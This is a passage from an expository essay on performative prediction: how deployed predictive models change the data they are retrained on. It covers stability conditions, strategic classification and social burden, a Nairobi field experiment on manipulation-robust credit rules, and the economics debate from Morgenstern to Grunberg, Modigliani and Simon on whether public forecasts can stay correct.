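The stable model's predictions are exactly right, and all its remaining error comes from not knowing which borrowers will default. The optimum exaggerates the risk by nearly seven points but still has the lower error, because the exaggeration pushes the risky group closer to certain default and the safe group closer to certain repayment, which makes both easier to predict. If the bank started with the optimum and retrained in the ordinary way, θ would fall to 0.267, then 0.253, and return to 0.25.

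The difference in error is small here. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two kinds of model are close together if the response is weak and the loss is curved enough. The distance between them is at most 2*L*ε/γ, where *L* is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data, ε measures the strength of the response, and γ measures the curvature of the loss. Kehrenberg and colleagues caution that the two can be far apart even for simple distribution maps, in which case retraining leads to the wrong model.

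A stable point is much easier to recognise than an optimum. An operator can check for stability by retraining and seeing whether the model changes. To confirm an optimum, the operator would have to know what data every other possible model would have produced, including models nobody has used. Any method of finding the optimum therefore needs some information about how people would respond, which a self-model is supposed to provide.

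But a model that has stopped changing isn't necessarily stable in this sense, because the definition covers all the cases in the population, with correct labels. The insurer whose fraudsters switched to genuine receipts trains only on flagged claims. It can therefore get the same model back every month, which looks to the insurer like successful convergence, even though another model would fit the full set of claims better.

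### People who remember earlier models

In the framework as Perdomo and colleagues set it out, the data depend only on the model in use, as if people forgot every earlier one. Brown and colleagues let the data depend on the previous state of the population too. If *d* stands for the data in a given round, their transition map is

$$d_t = \mathrm{Tr}(d_{t-1};\, \theta_t)$$

This can make convergence harder. Suppose crime in the police district carries over, so each month's average is 10 plus 0.6 times the forecast plus 0.6 times the previous average. Because the forecast is the previous average, the two effects add up to 1.2, and the forecast grows from 10 to 22 to 36.4 and keeps growing. An analyst who measured the effect of the forecast over only one month would find a *k* of 0.6 and wrongly expect the forecast to settle. If the force kept one forecast for long enough, it would find that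 each extra predicted crime eventually adds 1.5 recorded crimes.

Brown and colleagues use an example of this form to show that their stricter condition for convergence is necessary. Retraining converges if ε(1 + β/γ) is below 1, where ε now limits the effect of both the model and the previous data. With squared error, this condition lowers the permitted sensitivity from 1 to 0.5.

Slow responses can also help. Suppose instead that only half the population reacts to the forecast each month. With *k* at −1.2, the forecast no longer swings ever wider. It goes from 10 to 4, then 4.6, then 4.54, and settles at about 4.55. Because only some people react at once, the force can adjust before it overcorrects. With *k* at 1.2, the forecast still grows, but more slowly.

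People often differ in how soon they hear about a new model. Brown and colleagues simulated three equal groups of borrowers. One group reacted to the current model, one to the previous model and one to the model before that. Retraining every round reached the stable point sooner than waiting for all three groups to catch up, but waiting took fewer retrainings. Over the first ten rounds, the best-informed group received predictions 2 to 2.4 per cent more favourable than the worst-informed group did.

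The time an operator would have to wait varies widely in practice. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that traffic adjusts to a navigation app within hours, while borrowers may take years to adapt to a lending rule. They know of no solution when the response is that slow and the operator can learn about it only by deploying real models.

### Adversaries who switch all at once

All these guarantees assume that a small change in the model produces a small change in the data. A smuggling gang can easily break this assumption. Suppose the gang uses two ports, A and B, and a customs service predicts what share of the goods will come through A. If the prediction is at least one half, the service sends all its officers to A, and otherwise it sends them all to B. The gang finds out where the officers are and uses the other port.

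If the service predicts 0, its officers go to B and all the goods come through A. When the model is retrained on that month's data, it predicts 1, so the officers go to A and the goods come through B. The predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever, and each one is completely wrong. Perdomo and colleagues use an abstract version of this example to show that a stable point may not exist.

*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) notes that the original analysis also leaves out responses that are smooth but strong. A stable point may exist in such cases, but *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* shows that almost as soon as εβ/γ exceeds 1, finding one becomes as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, which nobody knows how to do efficiently.

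Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid both obstacles by using a mixture of models instead of a single one. The operator trains each new model on the whole history instead of the latest month. Once training ends, it picks one of these models at random for each prediction. Farina and Perdomo prove that after enough rounds the mixture is close to stable, meaning that no single model would have done noticeably better on the data the mixture produced. The proof requires a suitable loss and a training method whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight, but no assumption about how people respond.

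In the port example, training on the whole history gives predictions of 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2 and so on, which approach 1/2. The squared error falls from 1 to about 1/4, the lowest possible here. The officers still catch nobody, because they go to A whenever the prediction is 1/2 and the goods come through B, and they go to B whenever it is lower and the goods come through A.

The mathematics is sound, but it concerns prediction error, and the customs service wants to find contraband. Farina and Perdomo also assume that people respond to the particular model the operator has drawn. If the officers drew a port at random after the gang had committed its goods, they would catch the gang about half the time, but in the theorem the draw comes before the response.

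Real responses are probably smoother when more people respond independently. If 100 smugglers each have a different cost of changing ports, inspecting slightly more parcels at port A may cause only one or two to leave. The overall data then change only slightly, even though each smuggler's choice is all or nothing. If one gang controls all 100 consignments, the same increase may move none of them or all of them. Card thieves could also behave like a single gang if they all buy the same instructions from one seller.

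Farina and Perdomo cite school data from Wisconsin as evidence that abrupt responses are common. Schools often help pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and the actual graduation rate jumps at the cutoff. Outcomes can therefore jump for individuals, but they may not jump for the population, since a slight change in the model might move only a few pupils across the cutoff.

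Dalvi and colleagues simulated a spam contest that never settled. It is closer to the gang's case because it had a single adversary. In Colombia, by contrast, the response to the poverty cutoff built up over several years.

### What nobody has measured

Kehrenberg and colleagues found no study that had collected a real distribution map. Collecting one would require deploying many models on real people and recording how the data changed after each one, which would be slow, expensive and sometimes unethical. Even then, researchers would know the response only to the models they had tried. Most experiments therefore take a real data set and add an invented rule for how people react, as in the simulations of borrowers. Some studies use real outcomes in cases where predictions change what happens to people but not their recorded features, as with the pupils.

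Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they see no clear way to check in practice whether a population responds according to a fixed rule, as their theorems assume, or how sensitive that rule is. A fixed rule is especially doubtful when the population includes adversaries. A thief who has invented a new method in response to one model will still know it when the bank brings that model back, and so may respond differently the second time. A transition map can represent this memory in principle, but only if the new method leaves some trace in the data.

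Operators can at least watch how much their models change from one retraining to the next. In the police example with *k* at 0.5, the forecast rises by 5, then 2.5, then 1.25. With *k* at −1.2, it falls by 12, then rises by 14.4. Dividing each change by the one before it gives *k*, without any theory of why people react. Real models have many settings, and ordinary drift would blur the estimate, but changes that keep growing or reversing would still be a useful warning. Their absence would be less informative, because the insurer's model doesn't change much either.

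## Giving the model an account of its own effects

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas warned against using past correlations to predict the effects of a new policy, because the policy can change the expectations those correlations depend on. Unemployment, for example, had tended to be low when inflation was high. But if a government raised inflation to create jobs, firms and workers would come to expect it and set prices and wages accordingly, and unemployment would return to about where it started.

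This is close to Goodhart's law, but it also led economists to look for a remedy. Jagadeesan and colleagues recount that many economists began to derive forecasts for the whole economy from assumptions about individuals, hoping these would anticipate the response to a policy. What people want and can afford should change less under a new policy than what they do. People who give a detector a self-model similarly hope that it will anticipate how adversaries respond to the detector.

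### Who knows, what they can change and what it costs

A customs service that wanted a self-model would first need to know who learns about its detector. Smugglers learn from seizures, honest traders from delays, and officers from working with the system every day. The service would then need to know what each group can change. A smuggler can choose another port or declare a different value, while an officer can alter the record of a search. Finally, it would need to know how difficult or expensive each change is, and how much the person making the change would gain from a verdict of "clear".

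The service must forecast how people will react as well as who will, because disguise changes only the features, giving up changes the outcome, and bribing an officer to record a clean search changes only the label. With all this information, the service could predict the data that any rule would produce, so a complete self-model amounts to an estimate of the distribution map.

Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that if the estimate is good enough to use in simulations, an operator can test as many models as it likes without deploying any of them. Such an estimate is hard to get.

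### Assuming the costs

The easiest way to give the model this account is to assume how much effort people need to change their features, then solve the Stackelberg game between operator and public. The operator works out, for each rule it might announce, who would change their features and whom the rule would then misjudge. It picks the rule with the fewest mistakes. In the earlier example, a verdict of "clear" was worth 10 units to everyone, and lowering a score by one point took 1 unit.

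| Threshold | Original scores of people who move | Original scores of people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 to 60 | 60 and above |
| 45 | 45 to 55 | 55 and above |
| 40 | 40 to 50 | 50 and above |

A threshold of 40 therefore gives the same verdicts as a threshold of 50 would have given if nobody had reacted.

But honest people who score between 40 and 50 now have to pay for a verdict they would otherwise have got free. Someone at 42 pays a little over 2 units, and someone at 49 pays a little over 9. A thousand honest traders spread evenly over that range would pay about 5,000 units in total. The service's error rate doesn't include this cost. Smitha Milli and colleagues drew attention to it in 2019, and researchers now measure it as "social burden", the average cost that people who deserve a good verdict must pay to get one. An operator can include the burden when it chooses a rule, but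 it has to decide how many missed smugglers to accept for a given saving to honest traders.

The operator can do this calculation without knowing how everybody would react. Jagadeesan and colleagues show that the best rule depends only on how people near the threshold behave, provided that nobody spends more on a good verdict than it is worth and that a further mild assumption holds. In the example, under any plausible estimate of the costs, someone who scores 90 won't try to get below 40.

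It does matter whether people near the threshold face the same costs. Suppose a clear verdict is worth 20 units to a smuggler but only 5 to an honest trader. With a threshold of 40, smugglers who originally scored between 50 and 60 get through, while honest traders who scored between 45 and 50 are flagged because clearing themselves isn't worth the effort. Lowering the threshold to 30 would stop those smugglers but also flag honest traders who originally scored as low as 35, so no single threshold restores the original separation.

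People's reactions can also make smugglers easier to tell apart from honest people. This happens when the change is easy for honest people and hard for smugglers, as when a customs service asks for original invoices. So an operator needs to know who finds each change easy, as well as how easy it is on average.

### Deploying different models and watching the response

An operator can try to measure the response, rather than assume it, by deploying more than one model. In the earlier example, a bank's interest rates push risky borrowers towards default. The bank predicts that a risky borrower will default with probability 0.5 + θ, but the true probability, unknown to the bank, is 0.7 + 0.2θ. If the bank uses a θ of 0.2 for a while, 74 per cent of risky borrowers default. If it then uses 0.25, 75 per cent do. Raising θ by 0.05 has raised the default rate by one percentage point, so the bank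 can infer that the default probability rises by 0.2 times any increase in θ, and that 70 per cent would default if θ were 0.

The bank can now calculate the error that any other θ would produce and find the optimum, 0.333. Researchers call this a plug-in method because the operator plugs an estimate of the distribution map into the formula for performative risk and treats the estimate as correct.

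Performative gradient descent, which Zachary Izzo and colleagues introduced in 2021, improves the model in small steps instead. At each step it estimates how the error would change if θ went up slightly. That change has two parts:

$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{PR}}{d\theta} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\left[\frac{\partial \ell(z;\theta)}{\partial \theta}\right]}_{\text{the model changes}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\,\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(z)}{\partial \theta}\right]}_{\text{the data change}}$$

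Here *p*_θ(*z*) is the probability of seeing case *z* when model θ is in use. Ordinary retraining uses only the part labelled "the model changes". That part is zero at the bank's stable point, θ = 0.25, so retraining stops there. The part for the data is −0.1 there, so raising θ by 0.01 would reduce the average squared error by about 0.001. At θ = 0.333 the two parts cancel.

To calculate the part for the data, the bank must know how the probabilities depend on θ. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2026) notes that Izzo's method works only if the operator knows the mathematical form of the distribution map, and that later versions replace this with other assumptions about how the data shift. Even with the right form, small steps are sure to lead to the optimum only if the performative risk is bowl-shaped.

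The bank also needs a lot of data. Even if it sees 10,000 risky borrowers under each of its two models, its estimate of the effect could fall anywhere between −0.04 and 0.44 by chance (a 95 per cent range). The plug-in method would choose a θ of about 0.24 at the low end of that range and 0.5 at the high end, which means predicting that every risky borrower will default.

Comparing models that are further apart, with θ at 0 and then at 0.5, would make the estimate about ten times as precise for the same number of borrowers. But the bank would first have to treat every borrower as equally likely to default or repay, and then treat every risky borrower as certain to default. It would also have to assume that the effect is linear in θ between those two values.

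### Treating the prediction as a cause

Banks already hold records of past predictions and what happened afterwards, which would be a cheaper source of information if they could use it. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, worked out when that is possible. They treat the prediction as a cause, like a drug in a medical trial, and try to estimate

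$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,Y \mid X = x,\ \mathrm{do}(\hat{Y} = \hat{y})\,\big]$$

This is the average outcome for people with features *x* if the model gave them the prediction *ŷ*, whatever it actually predicted. An operator who knew this quantity could evaluate a new model before using it on anyone.

An operator who ignores how predictions affect outcomes will make larger errors when the model changes. In a simple case where each prediction shifts the outcome by α times its value, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that the extra squared error is α² times the average squared difference between the old and new predictions. The extra error is therefore small after a minor update but can be large after a complete redesign.

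Training a second model to predict the outcome from both the features and the recorded prediction generally doesn't isolate the prediction's effect on the outcome. Most models always give the same prediction for the same features, so if every borrower with heavy debts was also predicted to default, we can't tell from the records whether the debts or the prediction (through the higher interest rate) caused the defaults. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that in this case the effect can't be identified without further assumptions, however many records there are, and they give three conditions under which it can.

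If the old model's predictions included some random noise, borrowers with identical features received different predictions, and comparing their outcomes reveals the prediction's effect. This works for any new model whose predictions had some chance of occurring under the old one. Some organisations already add noise to protect people's privacy. A lender usually can't, because it would be setting interest rates partly at random.

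**When the model is more complex than the true relationship.** Suppose the risk of default rises in a straight line with debt, but the bank's model contains a term for debt squared. If recorded defaults follow a curve of the same shape, the curve must come from the predictions. This holds only if the effects of the prediction and the features simply add together, and if the bank is right that the underlying relationship is straight. If that relationship is curved, the bank will mistake the curve for an effect of its own model.

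When a prediction takes only a few values, the bank can estimate its effect by comparing borrowers near a cutoff. Suppose it sorts borrowers into "high risk" and "low risk". Those just on either side of the cutoff are nearly identical but pay different rates. If 31 per cent default just above the cutoff and 27 per cent just below it, the "high risk" label has raised the default rate by about four percentage points. The bank can't make this comparison far from the cutoff, so it has to assume that the effect is the same for everyone.

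Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these conditions on US census records, to which they added an invented effect of predictions on outcomes. Including the prediction as a feature let the second model accurately forecast what would happen under a new model when any one of the conditions held, but made its forecasts worse when none did. Because the researchers invented the effect, the test confirms the mathematics but does not show how often the conditions hold in practice. They recommend using the method to guide small updates rather than large ones.

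The method also requires operators to save each prediction alongside the outcome. A more serious limitation for fraud detection is that the method assumes predictions affect outcomes but not features. That is plausible for a pupil who gets extra help after a low score, but a card thief reacts mainly by changing the features. Strategic classification assumes the opposite, that people change their features while the truth about them stays the same. A customs service that deters some smugglers and drives others to disguise their goods would need a method that allows both outcomes and features to change.

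### An experiment with phones in Kenya

*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports the best test so far of a self-model on real people, a field experiment in Nairobi. The researchers believe it is the first to deploy a rule of this kind and measure its performance. Many Kenyan lenders decide whether to make small loans by analysing how applicants use their phones, and borrowers have learned which habits raise their credit limits. The researchers were not allowed to make loans, so they built an app that recorded phone use and paid people according to what it inferred about them.

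*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, reports that 1,557 people took part. In some weeks they had no incentive to change their behaviour, which showed how they normally used their phones. In other weeks the app offered them money for one behaviour, such as 3 shillings for every text sent in the evening. The researchers chose the behaviour and the amount at random, and sometimes deducted money instead of paying it.

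They assumed that each additional change is harder than the last. If someone normally sends *x* texts a week and raises this to *x′*, the cost is ½*C*(*x′* − *x*)², where *C* measures how hard texting is to change. If the app pays β per text, the person keeps adding texts until one more costs as much as it earns. That happens at

$$x' = x + \frac{\beta}{C}$$

The researchers knew β and could see how far behaviour moved, so they could solve for *C*. The paper's online appendix (2026) gives *C* as about 0.035 for sending texts, 0.48 for making calls and 1.11 for receiving them, with payments measured in US cents. A payment of one cent per action would produce about 29 extra texts a week, two extra outgoing calls or one extra incoming call. This makes sense, since people can send texts on their own but need someone else to ring them to receive a call.

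The adjusted rule uses these numbers to choose its weights. If *y* is the correct decision for a person, the researchers looked for the α and β that minimise the average of

$$\Big(y - \alpha - \beta\Big(x + \frac{\beta}{C}\Big)\Big)^2$$

An ordinary rule leaves out β/*C*, which amounts to assuming that people will go on behaving as before. This wouldn't matter if everyone added 29 texts, because the rule could subtract 29 from everybody. It does damage because some people can change their behaviour more easily than others. In the 2020 version, people at the 90th percentile of skill found it 2.5 times as easy as people at the 10th. The adjusted rule therefore gives less weight to habits that are easy to change, such as texting, and more to those that are hard to change.

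In the last phase, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings, about ten US dollars, if it classified them as, for instance, high earners. It used an ordinary rule for some participants and the adjusted one for others. It also showed some participants the exact formula in plain language, with sliders that showed how much they would earn by changing each habit.

The adjusted rule was more accurate on average. Disclosing the formula made the ordinary rule perform 23 per cent worse, but the adjusted rule only 9.3 per cent worse. Both figures are imprecise, with 95 per cent ranges of roughly 11 to 35 and 1 to 18. They also differ between versions of the paper. The 2020 version gave 23 and about 8 per cent, and a later one, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023), gave 17 and 6. In all three versions, the ordinary rule's performance fell by more than twice as much as the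 adjusted rule's.

This is good evidence that a measured self-model can help, but the conditions were favourable. The participants had agreed to take part, they were playing for small sums a week at a time, and the researchers could pay them to reveal how easily they could change their behaviour. A customs service can't pay smugglers to show how easily they could switch ports. The underlying predictions were also weak. In the 2020 version, a dozen phone habits explained only about 2 per cent of the differences in income. And the field test compared the adjusted rule with an ordinary rule, not with one that engineers kept retraining as people reacted.

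### When the costs are wrong

The 2020 version compares the adjusted rule with retraining, but only in a simulation. The simulation has three behaviours, and the most informative one is also the easiest to fake. Some of the simulated people find faking ten times as easy as others do. The researchers also tested an adjusted rule with a bad self-model, which set the difficulty of changing behaviour at twice its true value and left out how changing one behaviour affects the difficulty of changing another.

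| Rule | Average squared error once people react |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3,961 |
| Ordinary, retrained once | 626 |
| Ordinary, retrained twice | 8.4 |
| Adjusted, wrong costs | 10.8 |
| Adjusted, wrong costs, then retrained once | 4.4 |
| Adjusted, correct costs | 1.9 |

The researchers picked this example to show how badly ordinary rules can fail, so the size of the gap means little, but the order of events is more informative. After two rounds of retraining, the ordinary rule was slightly better than the bad self-model, and nobody had to study how people behave. The self-model let the operator skip the two disastrous rounds. This matters little for a spam filter that engineers can update every hour, but a great deal for a lender that may not discover its losses for a year. Retraining also needed the data from every earlier round. When the simulated operator used only the latest round,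 the rule kept alternating between high and low weight on the easily faked behaviour.

Operators who can't run experiments might ask people how much they would change their behaviour for a given reward. Björkegren and colleagues tried this too. Their experiment found that, of seven behaviours their rules used, the hardest to change was about 100 times as hard as the easiest. The survey answers implied a ratio of only about 1.5. Yet the researchers calculated that, once people were told the rule, a rule for predicting income based on the survey answers would still avoid about four fifths of the error avoided by one based on the experiment. For predicting intelligence, the survey answers brought no improvement. Both results are forecasts from the researchers' model of behaviour, since they did not try the survey-based rules on participants.

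The number of effects to measure also grows quickly with the number of behaviours. Sixty behaviours have sixty costs of their own and 1,770 pairs in which changing one could make the other easier or harder to change. Even with more than 1,500 people, the researchers could not estimate the pair effects reliably, so they set them all to zero. Banks and customs services face a further difficulty because they already use detectors, so people's present behaviour is partly a reaction to the existing rule. The appendix gives a method for estimating costs and natural behaviour together in that case, but the operator must still vary the rule at random, and the estimates depend more heavily on the assumed form of the cost.

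### When people believe something else

A self-model can have the right costs and still fail because it is wrong about what people think the rule is. Operators sometimes cause this themselves. A bank may publish a simplified version of its credit score and make its decisions with a more complicated one, so that applicants adapt to a model the bank doesn't use. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues extend performative prediction to this situation by using one model for the decisions and another for people's response:

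$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{disclosed}})}\big[\ell(z;\theta_{\text{used}})\big]$$

They prove that an operator who can disclose one model and use another can get a lower error than one who uses the model it discloses. In the threshold example, suppose the customs service announces a threshold of 60 but uses 50. People who score between 60 and 70 pay to get just below 60, and the service flags them anyway. People between 50 and 60 think they are safe and do nothing, and the service flags them too. The service catches everyone it wanted to catch, and nobody below 50 pays anything.

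In that example the lie harms only people the service wants to stop, but Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues are concerned with borrowers and customers, who may spend money to meet criteria that don't count. They found that institutions' concern for their reputation would not protect people enough, and they argue for regulation. A self-model that depends on a lie is also unreliable, because people can discover the lie. Everyone flagged at 59 has learned that the announced threshold is false. Once word gets round that the real one is 50, people between 50 and 60 will start lowering their scores, and the service will miss them if its self-model still assumes that they believe the announcement.

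### When people find a new method

Something that is hard to fake can also become easier to fake when somebody finds a new way to get the same result. For example, a bank's assumption that old accounts are hard to fake stops being true once thieves can buy them. The assumption may have been accurate when the bank made it, and no earlier data would have revealed the change.

Björkegren and colleagues tried to prepare for this. Before the experiment, they held focus groups to find the most effective ways of changing each habit, and they shared the results with all the participants. They compare this to hiring friendly hackers to look for weaknesses. It brings the measured costs closer to what they would be after people had time to learn, but it finds only tricks the focus groups can think of, for behaviours the researchers have already chosen to study.

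A method that leaves every measured feature unchanged is even harder to anticipate. The insurance fraudsters, for example, switched from forged receipts to genuine ones. A self-model that covered only the cost of forging a better receipt would have predicted that most of them would give up once the forgery detector improved, and the insurer's records would have seemed to confirm this.

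## When an announced prediction can be correct, and when it steers the outcome

With a good enough self-model, an operator could predict how people would respond to any forecast it might announce. But there may still be no correct forecast to announce, because people may respond to each one in a way that makes it false. Economists were arguing about this problem in the 1920s.

### Holmes, Moriarty and the train to Dover

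In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic theory and statistics alone could not make economic forecasting possible. His reason, according to *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), was that a forecast causes people to change what it predicts. He illustrated the problem with a Sherlock Holmes story.

Holmes takes a train from London to Dover, where he can cross to France. Professor Moriarty, who wants to kill him, follows in another train. The only stop on the way is Canterbury. If Moriarty expects Holmes to go all the way, he should go to Dover. Holmes can work that out and get off at Canterbury. Moriarty can work that out too and stop at Canterbury, in which case Holmes should stay on to Dover. More reasoning can't settle where either man should get off, because every correct prediction by one gives the other a reason to do something else.

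Two opponents can't both predict each other perfectly and both act on their predictions, although one of them can. Habryka's *Diagonalization* gives a short proof using rock, paper, scissors. If A predicts that B will play rock, A plays paper. But if B also predicts A perfectly, B knows that paper is coming and plays scissors, so A's prediction was wrong.

The proof applies only to opponents. A comment on Habryka's post points out that there may be no difficulty if neither side wants to go against the prediction. For example, two drivers approaching each other can each predict that the other will keep left, and both be right.

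### A poll that allows for its own effect

Most people who hear an economic forecast are neither trying to help the forecaster nor working against him. Farmers who hear that wheat will be cheap next year plant less of it because they want to make money, and the price may then rise. Two papers in 1954 argued that reactions like this need not make a forecast wrong. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) dealt with prices, and Herbert Simon's paper dealt with elections.

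Suppose a pollster finds in private that 60 per cent of voters will support a candidate. If the pollster publishes a forecast *p*, some supporters stay at home when victory looks safe, and more turn out when it looks doubtful:

$$\text{support after publication} = 0.60 - 0.3\,(p - 0.5)$$

Publishing a forecast of 60 per cent lowers the result to 57, so the forecast is wrong. Publishing 57 produces a result of 57.9. Publishing 57.7 produces a result of 57.7, so the forecast is correct even though everyone has heard it and reacted to it. Simon also considered the opposite case, the bandwagon effect, in which voters move towards the expected winner. If the reaction is equally strong in that direction, the correct forecast is 64.3 per cent.

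Such a number exists if the result changes without jumps as the forecast rises from 0 to 100 per cent. The result can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 100, so the two must be equal somewhere in that range. Grunberg and Modigliani proved this with Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which also covers forecasts of several quantities at once.

The proof holds however strongly people react, but knowing that a correct forecast exists doesn't provide a way to find it. When each crime the police predicted lowered the recorded number by 1.2, retraining never settled on a forecast, even though a forecast of 4.55 crimes would have been correct.

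Grunberg and Modigliani assumed that the forecaster could already make correct private forecasts. They reasoned that such a forecaster must know how people form expectations and act on them, and therefore how people will react to a public forecast. That is a strong assumption, but a rough estimate of the reaction is often good enough. If the pollster believes the reaction is 0.3 and it is really 0.5, publishing 57.7 per cent leads to a result of 56.2, an error of 1.5 points. Publishing the private figure of 60 would have produced an error of 5 points.

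The 1954 papers had a large influence on economics. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), John Muth built on them in 1961 when he founded the theory of rational expectations, which assumes that people's forecasts are right on average given what they know. The paper adds that Modigliani and Simon both disliked that theory, and that their proofs showed only that a forecast *might* stay accurate after people react to it.

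Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended the question to whole economies under uncertainty and found that, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still maintained that in most cases where a public prediction defeats itself, at least one other prediction would have been correct.

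### Where the proof fails

In the most recent criticism, *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, the Oxford philosopher Harel (2026) accepts the proof but doubts that its conditions hold. The proof requires that the quantity has a lower and an upper limit, that people's response is a definite function of the forecast, and that this function has no jumps. Harel argues that the last two conditions often fail, and that people's reactions therefore make correct prediction impossible in at least some cases.

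He points out that a town with ten voters can't give a candidate 57.7 per cent, because only whole votes exist. This can leave no correct forecast. If the reaction in the poll were 0.9 instead of 0.3, a forecast of five votes would bring six, a forecast of six would bring five, and no other forecast would be correct either. But the pollster would be wrong by only one vote, and in a city of 100,000 voters an error of about one vote would make no practical difference.

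A sudden switch in behaviour is more serious. Suppose the candidate gets 48 per cent of the vote if the forecast shows a win, because supporters relax, and 52 per cent otherwise. Then no forecast of the share can be correct, and whoever the pollster names as the winner will lose.

Only a downward jump in the result can rule out a correct forecast. The result is at or above the lowest possible forecast and at or below the highest, and an upward jump can't carry it from above the forecast to below. So if voters rushed to support anyone the polls showed winning, a correct forecast would still exist. Harel borrows an economic example from Richard Henshel, in which shops charge $39.99 because many customers refuse to pay $40. That refusal may well cause a jump in demand, but it doesn't establish whether the jump rules out every correct forecast of the price. Harel accepts that each such case needs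 its own examination.

Harel also considers people who respond to a forecast by inventing something new. If astronomers announce that an asteroid will hit the Earth, an engineer may invent a way to deflect it, and nobody could have included that invention in the forecast. Harel concedes that inventions are hard to predict even when nobody has made a forecast, but he thinks a forecast can prompt inventions that would not otherwise have happened. The insurance fraudsters who stopped forging receipts and submitted genuine ones are a more ordinary example.

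Finally, people may want to prove the forecaster wrong. Grunberg and Modigliani compared this to a game of matching coins in which one player must show his coin first. They accepted that correct public prediction is then impossible, but did not think such cases were important in practice. Harel disagrees, and suggests that firms may create shortages after a government caps their prices, to discredit the officials who set the cap. He admits that this would be hard to verify because the firms would hide it. A cap can also cause a shortage just by making production less profitable, so his example doesn't establish much.

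Crime detection provides a better example. The gang with two ports did not care whether the customs service's forecasts were accurate, but it made each one false by avoiding the officers. A detector with an informed adversary is normally in this situation, which Grunberg and Modigliani set aside as a curiosity.

### Two lanes

Suppose a border crossing has two lanes and enough officers to search only one. If the border service announces which lane a smuggler will use and guards it, the smuggler takes the other one, so every definite forecast is wrong.

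The service can do better by choosing the guarded lane at random. Say that getting through the first lane is worth 3 to the smuggler, because it takes lorries, and getting through the second is worth 1. If he picks the guarded lane, he gets nothing. If the service guards the first lane with probability *g*, the first lane is worth 3(1 − *g*) to him on average, and the second is worth *g*. These are equal when

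$$3(1-g) = g, \qquad\text{so}\qquad g = \tfrac{3}{4}$$

The smuggler then gains nothing by preferring either lane. Now suppose the service loses whatever he gains. The service would do better to always guard the first lane if he used it more than a quarter of the time, and the second if he used it less. He must therefore use the first lane with probability 1/4 for neither side to have a reason to change. The service can publish that forecast, and its own probability of 3/4, without giving him a reason to act differently.

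With these probabilities, officers catch him on three journeys in eight, and he makes 0.75 per journey on average. If they always guarded the first lane, he would use the second and make 1 every time. Morgenstern and the mathematician John von Neumann solved the Holmes problem in the same way in 1944. With the values they assumed, Moriarty should go to Dover and Holmes should get off at Canterbury, each with probability 60 per cent, and Moriarty has a 48 per cent chance of catching Holmes.

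As in the two-port example, choosing at random helps only if the smuggler doesn't learn the outcome of the draw before he commits himself.

Errors in the service's assumed values also harm the forecast more than the guarding policy. Suppose the first lane is actually worth only 2 to the smuggler. With *g* at 3/4, the first lane is now worth 0.5 to him and the second 0.75, so he uses the second every time. The forecast that he would use the first lane a quarter of the time is badly wrong. Yet he makes only 0.75 per journey, compared with 0.67 if the service had known the true value and guarded the first lane two thirds of the time. A service that cares more about contraband than about forecasts can therefore tolerate quite large errors in its self-model.

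### Reaction or unpredictability

Northcott argues in *Reflexivity and fragility* (2022) that philosophers have worried too much about reactions to predictions. He thinks it matters more whether a relation is fragile, meaning that we can't predict when it will hold. Newton's theory of gravity predicts the motion of a newly discovered moon because gravity works the same way everywhere. The theory doesn't help us predict the motion of a toy moon that a child carries around a toy planet, since the child may get bored, tired or hungry. For that, we have to look into the details each time.

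Northcott uses examples to argue that a subject can be predictable even if it reacts to ideas about it, and unpredictable even if it doesn't. Human ideas about dogs have changed dogs through thousands of years of breeding, but breeders can still predict the results of a cross fairly well. Invasive plants don't react to what ecologists think of them, but ecologists still can't reliably predict which invasions will succeed.

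Ian Hacking, a philosopher, gives the example of schizophrenia, which has both problems. Early in the twentieth century, doctors saw hearing voices as a minor symptom that patients had no reason to hide. Reports of voices increased, and by the 1930s hearing voices had become the main symptom. After the war the diagnosis carried more stigma, patients reported voices less, and doctors gave the symptom less weight again. Nobody had a theory that predicted these changes. Northcott blames the unpredictable social attitudes behind them, because a reaction that followed a known rule would not have caused this problem.

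He also argues that understanding how people react can make the world more predictable. Once economists understood how a rumour could ruin a solvent bank, governments could guarantee deposits, which removes depositors' reason to run. He thinks that general scepticism about predicting people gives officials an excuse, because they cannot be held to account for a policy if nobody can predict its effect. In April 2020 the British health secretary, Matt Hancock, declined to say whether Covid-19 deaths would stay below 20,000 because he said it depended on how the public behaved.

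Harel replies that his kinds of reaction explain why reactive subjects are so often fragile. But the smuggler with two lanes suggests a stronger objection to Northcott, because the smuggler isn't fragile. He always takes the lane that the service doesn't name, so an observer who knew which lane the service was about to name, and kept quiet, could predict him perfectly. Yet any definite forecast he hears from the service will be wrong.

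Northcott's argument is about investigators who study people from outside, and it seems right for them. A detector's operator is rarely in that position. A customs service can keep its forecast secret, but it has to station its officers somewhere, and smugglers can react to them. However, Northcott's advice to look into the details is better than a theory of reactions for the insurer, which had never thought of genuine receipts.

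### More than one correct forecast

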